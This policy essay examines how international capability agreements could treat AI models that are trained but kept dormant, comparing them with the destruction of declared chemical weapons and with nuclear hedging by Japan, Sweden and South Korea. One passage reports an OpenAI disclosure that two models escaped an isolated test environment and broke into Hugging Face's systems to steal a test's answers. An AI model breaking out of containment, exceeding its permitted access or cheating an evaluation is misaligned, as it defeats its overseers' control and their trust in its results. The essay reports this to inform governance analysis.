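# Dormant AI models and hedging capacity: how capability agreements could handle models that are trained but not deployed

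## What is a dormant AI model, and why is it a problem for an agreement?

A dormant AI model is one that its developer has trained and kept but either does not use or does not offer outside the organisation. Such models complicate any capability agreement, meaning an agreement between states or companies that limits how capable their AI models may be, either directly or by limiting training. No such agreement between states is in force, though several AI companies and many of their employees have asked for the tools that would make one possible.

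A capability agreement would most obviously restrict the training of new, stronger models. But the parties would already have models when it took effect, and some of those might exceed the agreed limit. Halting training would not affect these existing models, or remove the chips, people and methods that produced them and could produce them again.

### What a developer holds once training ends

The systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT consist of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the program takes a piece of text, uses the weights to guess what comes next, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts each weight a tiny amount in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages score the model on whole tasks instead, but they still adjust the weights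 in response to the score. When training stops, the weights stop changing. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can then run the model, which engineers call inference.

Training a model takes far more arithmetic than producing a single answer with it. Engineers measure both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work back through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, all active on every token, on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁵. Before the model gives its first answer, the developer has therefore done as much arithmetic as 60 billion answers would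 require.

Training this model would take about ten weeks on 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Running one copy takes a few dozen of the same chips, mainly because the weights have to fit in their memory. At two bytes per weight, the file is two terabytes, small enough to fit on a drive that anyone can buy and to copy over a 10-gigabit network link in under half an hour.

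Using a model still costs money. Running a popular product can take more computing over its lifetime than training its model did, and a party that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies in parallel would need a very large number of chips. But nearly all the cost of having the capability comes before the first use. A second party that obtains the model file doesn't have to pay for the training run, the failed experiments, the data collection or the years of salaries.

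### Object, capacity, activity

An agreement could target an object, a capacity or an activity. Stored weights are an object, like a stockpile of nerve gas shells. Chips, skilled people and training methods make up a capacity, like a uranium enrichment plant. Training or running a model is an activity, and the closest parallel is probably a nuclear test, which happens at a particular time and which an observer may or may not notice.

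A government that destroys an artillery shell has one fewer, but deleting a model file doesn't show how many copies remain. The chips that could train a forbidden model also train permitted ones and serve ordinary customers, so hardly anyone proposes scrapping them all. An agreement also can't erase what engineers remember. Training and inference use electricity and occupy chips while they last, but a short run on a few dozen machines is easy to miss among a data centre's ordinary work.

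Parties can also get around a limit on just one of the three by using the others. If they delete their weights but keep everything else, they can retrain the model. If they give up most of their chips but keep the weights, the remaining chips may well be enough to run the model, because one copy needs so little hardware. If they only promise to stop an activity, they can resume it at any time.

### Three promises, and how to keep only some of them

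The matching commitments are easy to confuse. Non-development is a promise not to train a forbidden model, non-retention a promise not to keep one, and non-deployment a promise not to use one.

Suppose two governments agree that from 1 January nobody in either country may train a model above a certain level of capability. A company called Norvane finished training such a model in November. On 1 January it shuts down its large training runs, which fully satisfies the non-development promise, but it keeps the model's weights on a storage server. If the governments also agreed on non-deployment, Norvane can comply by leaving the model switched off. Only a non-retention promise would prohibit it from keeping the weights.

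A competitor in the other country trained a similar model but deleted every copy out of caution. Until June, the two companies look alike from outside because neither is training or running anything forbidden. When the agreement collapses in June, Norvane has its model running the same afternoon, while the competitor needs ten weeks to train a new one, assuming it still has the chips.

In a slightly different case, Norvane's engineers load the weights one night in March, have the model look for ways to make *permitted* training cheaper, and switch it off again in the morning. They have trained nothing, so they still comply with non-development. But they have broken non-deployment, even though no customer used the model and the server looks the same in April as it did in February. If they delete the weights in May, they will comply with non-retention from then on and still keep whatever they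 learned.

Whether Norvane broke its promise in March depends on what "deployment" means, which an agreement would have to define. In the AI industry the word often means release to customers. Under that definition Norvane did nothing wrong, because the promise would not cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it. "Development" is similarly ambiguous. A company that gives an old model a little further training has arguably developed something new, at a small fraction of the original cost.

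### The models that laboratories already hold

Leading laboratories already keep models stronger than the ones they sell. In the best-documented case, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview and did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic's stated reason was computer security. It said AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and cited Mythos Preview as proof. The company had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years and let an outsider crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without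 catching the problem. Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start, and that it first had to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, it gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while customers who already had Mythos Preview received a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling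 a public model of its class in about nine weeks, and it made both decisions itself.

The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks before restoring access, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A model in public use can therefore go dormant and come back without being retrained. By October, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals three tiers of access, which included a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

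For an agreement, the more important use of Mythos Preview took place inside Anthropic and began before the April announcement. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, includes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and such self-estimates tend to run high. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. By April, Mythos Preview had achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns against reading that result as a gain in real training speed. Even if the true gains were much smaller, a model that the public could not use was helping to build later models, and a promise not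 to release it would not have prevented this.

One of OpenAI's models is an example of dormancy in the stricter sense. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Nolan quotes the company as saying of the prototype that "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." Since OpenAI says it encrypted the prototype, not that it deleted it, the prototype presumably still exists, and whoever controls the key and the access list can reverse all of those steps. The account of what happened to it is also OpenAI's own, so outsiders are in roughly the position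 of a government that has been told by another that a forbidden model is safely in storage.

### Where diplomacy stands

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, argues that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Scientific American. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

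Anthropic wrote that a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly kept training could take the lead. Its essay includes no proposal for the models each laboratory would already have when the pause began, even though those models would determine who was ahead during it.

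Anthropic's call for a pause drew some suspicion. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. Anthropic's motive matters less than the lack of a system for carrying out a pause. The Next Web observed in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* that the checks, the thresholds and a body with the standing to call a pause did not exist.

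On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao were among those who signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan they did not want one. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

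Governments have not gone as far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI (which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence") and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit set no binding limit on AI, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

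Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers only one use of AI, so both countries can still train and keep any models they like. Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how the military rule would work, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

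The agenda item closest to dormant models is the testing of advanced models before their release. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such testing, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing tied to release would have missed OpenAI's prototype, which nobody planned to release, and would have come too late to cover the months when Anthropic's staff were already working with Mythos Preview.

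## What did it take to destroy the world's declared chemical weapons?

The destruction of chemical weapons is the fullest precedent for making governments give up something dangerous that they already hold. Under a treaty that took effect in 1997, eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while international inspectors watched. The treaty gave its original members ten years. The United States, the last to finish, took 26 years and was open about being late. Destroying the chemicals that Syria declared took little more than two years, but its declaration was incomplete, and inspectors are still finding what it left out.

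### Why a ban on use was not enough

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids using poisonous gases in war but does not limit making or storing them. Many states joined on condition that they could retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. A state could therefore keep thousands of tonnes of nerve agent and train soldiers to fire it without violating the protocol. The United States and the Soviet Union each built up a stockpile of tens of thousands of tonnes.

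The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development or retention. An AI agreement modeled on it would likewise ban deploying certain models but not developing or keeping them. Iraq, a party since 1931, could build chemical weapons without violating the Protocol, and it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, closed that gap. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I* sets out members' core promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, transfer them to anyone, or use them. That wording also rules out using them in retaliation. Members may not make military preparations to use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any that they own or that are in territory under their jurisdiction.

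The negotiators had difficulty defining a chemical weapon because some toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. Chlorine, for example, can kill people but is also used to purify drinking water. They therefore based the definition on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Separate lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, records the addition of the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the strictest list, in June 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons before any schedule named them.

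### Declare, inspect, destroy

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the system. Each state must first submit a declaration within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it, according to the summary in the OPCW's *Article I*. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and an inventory that includes empty munitions. States must also declare past transfers, so a weapon that one country gave away should appear on another country's list.

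Inspectors then visit each site and check its contents against the inventory. After that, the owner may move weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors stay at the destruction plants while the machinery is running. A member that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though no member did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

The rules sort weapons into three categories. Category 1, the most dangerous, covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Category 2 covers other toxic chemicals, such as phosgene, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment. The original members had five years to destroy Categories 2 and 3. For Category 1, they had to destroy 1% within three years of the Convention's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten, by April 2007. A state that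 couldn't meet this schedule could ask the other members to extend it, to April 2012 at the latest.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, so its first 1% was 400 tonnes. Destroying that much would show that Russia's first plant worked and that inspectors could do their job there, while leaving Russia with practically its whole arsenal in case another party cheated. The drafters wanted to build confidence early without leaving any state exposed during the process. Equal percentages also shrink the tonnage gap between large and small holders at every step, which the drafters called levelling out.

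The Convention requires destruction to be essentially irreversible. It bans dumping weapons at sea, burying them and burning them in open pits, all of which armies had done for decades.

Factories come under separate rules. A state had to stop production at once, close its plants within 90 days and, within ten years, destroy those that made the most dangerous agents. It could instead convert a plant to civilian work if the other members approved, and inspectors would keep inspecting it. Before Syria's latest declaration, members had declared 97 plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Ordinary chemical factories stayed open, although many could contribute to a weapons programme. Their owners report on the relevant chemicals and accept inspections.

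### Why Russia and the United States were late

Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the declared agents. Both fell behind, at different stages.

| Share of Category 1 destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | before the deadline | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 | by April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | mid-2007 | late 2009 |
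| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Russia's main difficulty was getting started. It had inherited the Soviet arsenal and a collapsed economy, and it did not open its first destruction plant, at Gorny on the Volga steppe, until December 2002. Foreign governments paid for part of the programme. Germany helped to equip Gorny, and the United States spent about a billion dollars on a plant at Shchuchye, near the border with Kazakhstan, where nerve agent was stored in artillery shells small enough to carry off. Once Russia had plants at all seven of its storage sites, the work went fairly quickly.

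The United States, by contrast, started early, in 1990, and had destroyed about 90% of its 27,800 tonnes by the beginning of 2012. The remaining 10% took eleven more years.

An American M55 rocket holds about five kilograms of sarin or VX in a thin tube, next to an explosive charge and a motor full of propellant. By the 1990s some of these rockets were leaking. Machines had to punch and drain each rocket behind blast walls, then treat the agent, the explosives and the contaminated metal separately. Congress had barred the Army from moving the stockpile across state lines, so each depot needed its own plant and its own environmental permits. People living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incinerators, and in 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives. The Pentagon chose to break the agents down with water or caustic solution. The Colorado plant started work in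 2016 and the Kentucky plant in 2019.

In the mid-1980s the Army expected to finish by 1994 for less than $2 billion. The final cost was about $40 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per tonne.

The members had already given both countries the longest extension the Convention allows. When it expired in April 2012, Russia had destroyed only about 62% of its stockpile, and both countries were in breach of the treaty. The members had expected this, and in December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under closer supervision. Each late state had to name a completion date, report regularly on its progress and receive visits from representatives of the other members, but none lost its voting rights.

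It probably mattered that no one was likely to punish Washington and Moscow whatever they did, but Albania also missed its deadline, by about ten weeks in 2007, and suffered no penalty either. In all three cases, the members knew how much was left and where it was, and inspectors were watching the total fall. A state gained little by being late, since it couldn't take a shell out of a declared bunker without a serious risk of being caught.

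The inspectors' certificate of September 2017 was accurate, but it covered only the declared stockpile, and members could not see anything Russia had kept off its list. The Salisbury attack took place in March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying that stockpile. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok, and Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. Russia had never declared a Novichok programme.

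### Syria and the weapons that were not on the list

A declaration can be incorrect, because something it lists is false, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and counting. To test completeness, they have to search places that nobody has told them about.

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, three weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid threatened airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Building destruction plants there was impractical during the civil war, so ships carried the chemicals away in 2014. An American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material on board a ship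 in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. All of the declared chemicals have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production plants on Syria's original list, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

From 2014 on, an OPCW team compared Syria's list with samples, documents and interviews and recorded 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. Syria kept revising its account under questioning. By October 2024 it had submitted 20 amendments admitting to parts of the programme it had previously left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Meanwhile, it continued to use chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine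 attack on Douma in 2018.

The members were much harder on Syria than on the United States and Russia, which had faced only more paperwork for destroying their weapons late. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the 2017 attacks, and to resolve the open questions about its initial declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights under the Convention, including its vote. Because Syria had been caught using the weapons as well as hiding them, its case doesn't clearly show how members punish concealment alone.

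For more than a decade, inspectors could show that something was missing but could not find it. Then Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened the sites and the archives. Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information pointing to more than 100 others, and inspectors had visited over 20 of these by May 2026. They interviewed people who had worked on the programme and took samples from rusting, buried barrels. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in the samples. The new authorities also handed over dozens of boxes of documents.

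In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals and equipment. The rockets were the type that had hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a 28th production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a previously unlisted chemical for making nerve agents. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first such destruction of Syrian munitions since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting.

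The work in Syria is far from over. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more production or weapons equipment, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria told the OPCW about them, and the army opened an investigation. War in the region forced inspectors out of the country in March. The new government's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible.

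The members restored Syria's vote in July, rewarding its access and candour well before anyone could give them a full account. They cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The original terms required Syria to complete all the measures from 2020 first, and as of late May it had completed none. The members had loosened that condition in November 2025 so that the Council could take progress into account.

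Libya and Albania, both smaller cases, also had chemical weapons that they did not declare at first. Libya declared a stockpile in 2004, and the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi found and declared more weapons in 2011. Albania joined the Convention believing that it had no chemical weapons, then discovered 16 tonnes of agent in a mountain bunker and reported it. An incomplete declaration may be a lie or a mistake, and inspectors can't tell which from the list alone. In Syria and Libya, the truth came out because the government changed, and a treaty can't control when that happens.

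### What states may keep

The Convention lets a state hold Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, as long as its total never exceeds one tonne and it acquires no more than one tonne in any year. Doctors need to test antidotes, and armies need to check that masks and detectors work against the actual chemicals.

Most production has to take place in a single small-scale facility that the state declares and inspectors visit. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The state may also approve one other site to make up to ten kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories working on research or medicine can make smaller amounts, and those making less than 100 grams a year do not have to declare it. A state that transfers any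 of these chemicals to another member has to give notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

The exemption is tolerable because a tonne of sarin, though it could kill a great many people, is too little for a military campaign, and because the vessel limits make it slow to produce much more. A tonne would fill only about 200 M55 rockets, and the United States once had hundreds of thousands of them.

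### What carries over to model weights

The declared baseline is the part of this system that transfers most directly to AI. An agreement could require each party to list its models above the limit, where it stores their weights, who can open the files and which outside organisations have received a copy. Inspectors could check the list against other evidence, since it might be incomplete, much as the OPCW compared Syria's list with samples and archives. Any unlisted copy would be a clear violation. The penalties on Syria would have been hard to justify if it had never had to submit a list.

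Deleting AI models in stages, as states did with chemical weapons, would make sense for political reasons but not technical ones. Chemical destruction took decades because the material was bulky, toxic and sometimes explosive. A developer can delete a two-terabyte file in minutes, so a party that asked for five more years would have no engineering excuse. But rivals that fear each other may still prefer to give up their models in steps, for the same reason that Russia began with 1%. Those steps could not be percentages, since a company that deletes 20% of its stored copies keeps all of its capability. They would have to be based on something else, such as how capable each model is.

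The leniency shown to states that were late in destroying their chemical weapons depended on conditions that model weights do not meet. An inspector can count the nerve gas shells in a bunker and tell if one is missing, but a model awaiting deletion can be copied over a network while the original file stays in place. Its owner can also run it overnight, as Norvane did in the earlier example. Leniency toward a party that is late in deleting a model would make sense only if something else kept the weights from being copied or used in the meantime.

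Hidden copies of a model are also a worse problem than hidden bombs. Syria's leftovers were heavy metal objects and leaking barrels, which could still be found twelve years later, and the soil around old chemical sites can hold traces of past activity. A drive in a safe leaves no such traces. Stored agent also often decays, while a model file will work as well in ten years as it does now, although newer models may have overtaken it by then. Proving that no copy survives is a separate technical question. Human sources, which helped in Syria, would still be useful because engineers remember which models they trained and companies keep records.

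A research exemption could copy much of the Convention's approach, with one declared facility, a stated purpose, regular inspection and a ban on passing the material on. Safety researchers and people building defences against a dangerous model would have good reasons to want one. The one-tonne limit has no direct equivalent, because a single copy of the weights contains the whole capability. The limit on vessel size translates better, as a limit on the facility's chips. As long as the weights stayed inside, staff could run a few copies to study the model but could not put a hundred thousand copies to work.

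For production, a data centre that could train a forbidden model is more like an ordinary chemical plant than a dedicated weapons plant, because it also does permitted work. The Convention's members destroyed or converted their dedicated weapons plants and left the rest of the industry running under inspection. Many members could make nerve agent again if they decided to. They accepted that risk partly because a new arsenal would take time to build and inspectors might notice the work.

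## Why do states keep the means to build a bomb without building one?

Nuclear energy raises the same difficulty as the chemical industry, because a country that can make its own reactor fuel can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Political scientists call this unused ability nuclear latency, and they call it hedging when a country keeps the ability on purpose. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about his book of the same name, Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) counted 33 countries, including those ten, that have had the most sensitive nuclear technology at some point since the 1940s. Some of the rest only wanted electricity. Others wanted to be able to build a bomb if they ever needed one, and a few have used that possibility to get things from their allies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to build a bomb but lets them keep nearly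 all of this capacity.

### Measuring how close a country is

To make a nuclear weapon, a country has to obtain fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), build it into a device, and fit the device to a missile or aircraft. Getting the material is by far the hardest part. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A country can instead get plutonium from a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium.

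Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, accordingly define latency as having a working plant of either type. Pilat (2014), in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, uses a much broader definition that covers money and expertise, including the tacit knowledge engineers gain only by doing the work. The narrow definition leaves out a lot, but it lets researchers count plants. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted 253 for the years 1939 to 2012. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists the process each plant used, the years it ran, and whether it had foreign help, served a military purpose or may have been built in secret.

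Some of these plants were factories and others were small laboratory setups, so Fuhrmann's book separates partial latency (the ability to make grams of fissile material) from full latency (the ability to make enough for at least one bomb). According to Sverre Lodgaard's review, thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency and ten went on to build weapons.

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticized the methods of earlier researchers who had measured latency through a country's general industry, with some odd results. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study had no direct data on explosives and electronics experts, so it used car, radio and television manufacturing as a proxy. It also assumed that a country that had run a research reactor for three years had enough nuclear engineers. Meyer found 34 countries capable of building a bomb in 1982.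 Richard Stoll updated the list but assumed that any country could buy uranium, and counted 48 for 1992. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, when North Korea had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first nuclear test.

The same confusion appears in public debate. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that by some estimates 40 countries or more would know how to make nuclear weapons if they had the material. Sagan found that Greenpeace had turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build them within several months.

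Sagan doubted that any single number could measure latency, since a government's urgency and competence affect how soon it could build a bomb as much as its equipment does. Still, the failed indexes are a reason to measure whatever is scarce. For AI, the nearest equivalent to fissile material is probably a large cluster of advanced chips. A measure that counted computer science graduates but not chips would repeat Meyer's mistake.

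### Kinds of hedging

The Israeli analyst Ariel Levite made hedging a standard term. In the 1960s, many governments expected dozens of states to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, written in the early 2000s, Levite tried to explain why this had not happened. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged countries to hold back, but he thought some of them had only paused. He defined hedging as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons with home-grown technology within several weeks to a few years. The definition includes states that are bluffing about having the option.

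*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of a book by Vipin Narang of MIT, describes how Narang sorts hedgers by the threats they face, their alliances and their domestic politics. Narang expects a country that faces no acute threat to practice "technical hedging", in which it develops useful technology and leaves its intentions vague. If a country faces an acute threat and a great power has formally promised to defend it, it becomes an "insurance hedger" and prepares to build a bomb in case its protector lets it down. If a threatened country has no such promise and its leaders and public can't agree on a bomb, it becomes a "hard hedger", which keeps the option ready while the argument continues.

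MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Narang's examples: Argentina and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers. Countries that agree to build a bomb stop hedging and either race for it openly, build it under the protection of a great power that has other priorities, or hide the work. Narang expects most future attempts to be hidden.

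Narang's scheme avoids Sagan's measurement problem because it classifies countries by their behavior rather than by how many months they would need to build a bomb. But Shaw points out that Narang studied only countries that had considered nuclear weapons, so his theory can't explain why most countries never did.

### Japan

Japan has more of the necessary material than any other country without a bomb. At the end of 2024 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and roughly four times as much in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so the domestic stock would be enough for around a thousand bombs. Japan also has enrichment technology, large solid-fuel space rockets and many nuclear engineers.

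Japan's official reason is energy. It has little fuel of its own and has wanted since the 1950s to recycle plutonium in its reactors. But an internal Foreign Ministry paper from 1969 recommended that Japan stay non-nuclear for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, has called the civilian programme a latent deterrent. According to Shaw, Narang found that whenever Japan's surroundings become more dangerous, its leaders mention the nuclear option in public, and the United States responds by repeating its promise to protect Japan.

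Hughes (2008) agreed that Japan had the plants and that its leaders had kept legal obstacles low, but did not think Japan had pursued hedging as a coherent national policy. He also expected any decision to build a bomb to split the public. Both views of hedging could be right, because a country can gain the means to build a bomb while developing nuclear power, without planning to, and its leaders can later recognise that those means are useful.

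The loss of American protection is the event most likely to lead Japan to build a bomb. An unnamed defence official quoted by Fuhrmann suggested that a North Korean missile landing on Japanese soil could also do so. In either case, Japan would have to divert plutonium that is under international inspection, which the inspectors would notice. It would then have to design and build a warhead, which, as far as anyone knows, it has never done.

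### Sweden

Sweden went further towards a weapon and then gave up most of what it had. It was neutral, close to the Soviet Union, and had no ally obliged to defend it. Its military research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, and by the late 1950s senior officers wanted about a hundred small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion fleet.

Sweden deliberately made its civilian and military programmes overlap. It chose reactors that ran on natural uranium, which it could mine at home, and that were well suited to making plutonium. One of them, at Ågesta, heated a suburb of Stockholm. Fuhrmann and Tkach date Sweden's nuclear latency from 1954, although the country could separate plutonium only at laboratory scale and never built a full-size reprocessing plant.

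Sweden's governing Social Democrats were badly divided over the bomb, and around 1959 they postponed the decision, which they called keeping "freedom of action". Researchers could study how to protect the country from nuclear weapons, and in practice this included a good deal of work on how to design them. With a parliamentary majority for the bomb and a few years to build the missing plant, Sweden could have produced an arsenal. But no majority formed, as conventional forces needed the money and public opposition grew. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and dismantled its plutonium laboratory in the early 1970s.

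Sweden shipped its last 3.3 kilograms of plutonium to the United States in 2012, more than forty years after it renounced the bomb. It had no formal security guarantee until it joined NATO in 2024.

### South Korea

South Korea had the guarantee from the start but stopped trusting it. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops, roughly a third of its force there, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States became suspicious after India's nuclear test in 1974, and threatened the financing of South Korea's power reactors and the alliance. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in early 1976. Park said publicly that his country would develop nuclear weapons if the United States removed its nuclear protection.

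Some of the scientists' work continued after Park's death. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that researchers had separated a trace of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, a small part of it to 77%. These amounts were far too small for a weapon, but the government had not declared them.

Today South Korea has around two dozen power reactors, years' worth of used fuel and capable ballistic missiles, but no industrial plant for enrichment or reprocessing, so its facilities are well behind Japan's. Politically, it may be closer than Japan to building a bomb. Polls regularly find that a large majority of South Koreans want one, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said the country might build one if the threat from North Korea grew. The United States responded that April by giving South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning. In November 2025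 it also backed a process meant to lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. If that happens, South Korea will have US consent to acquire the one capability it lacks for making a bomb.

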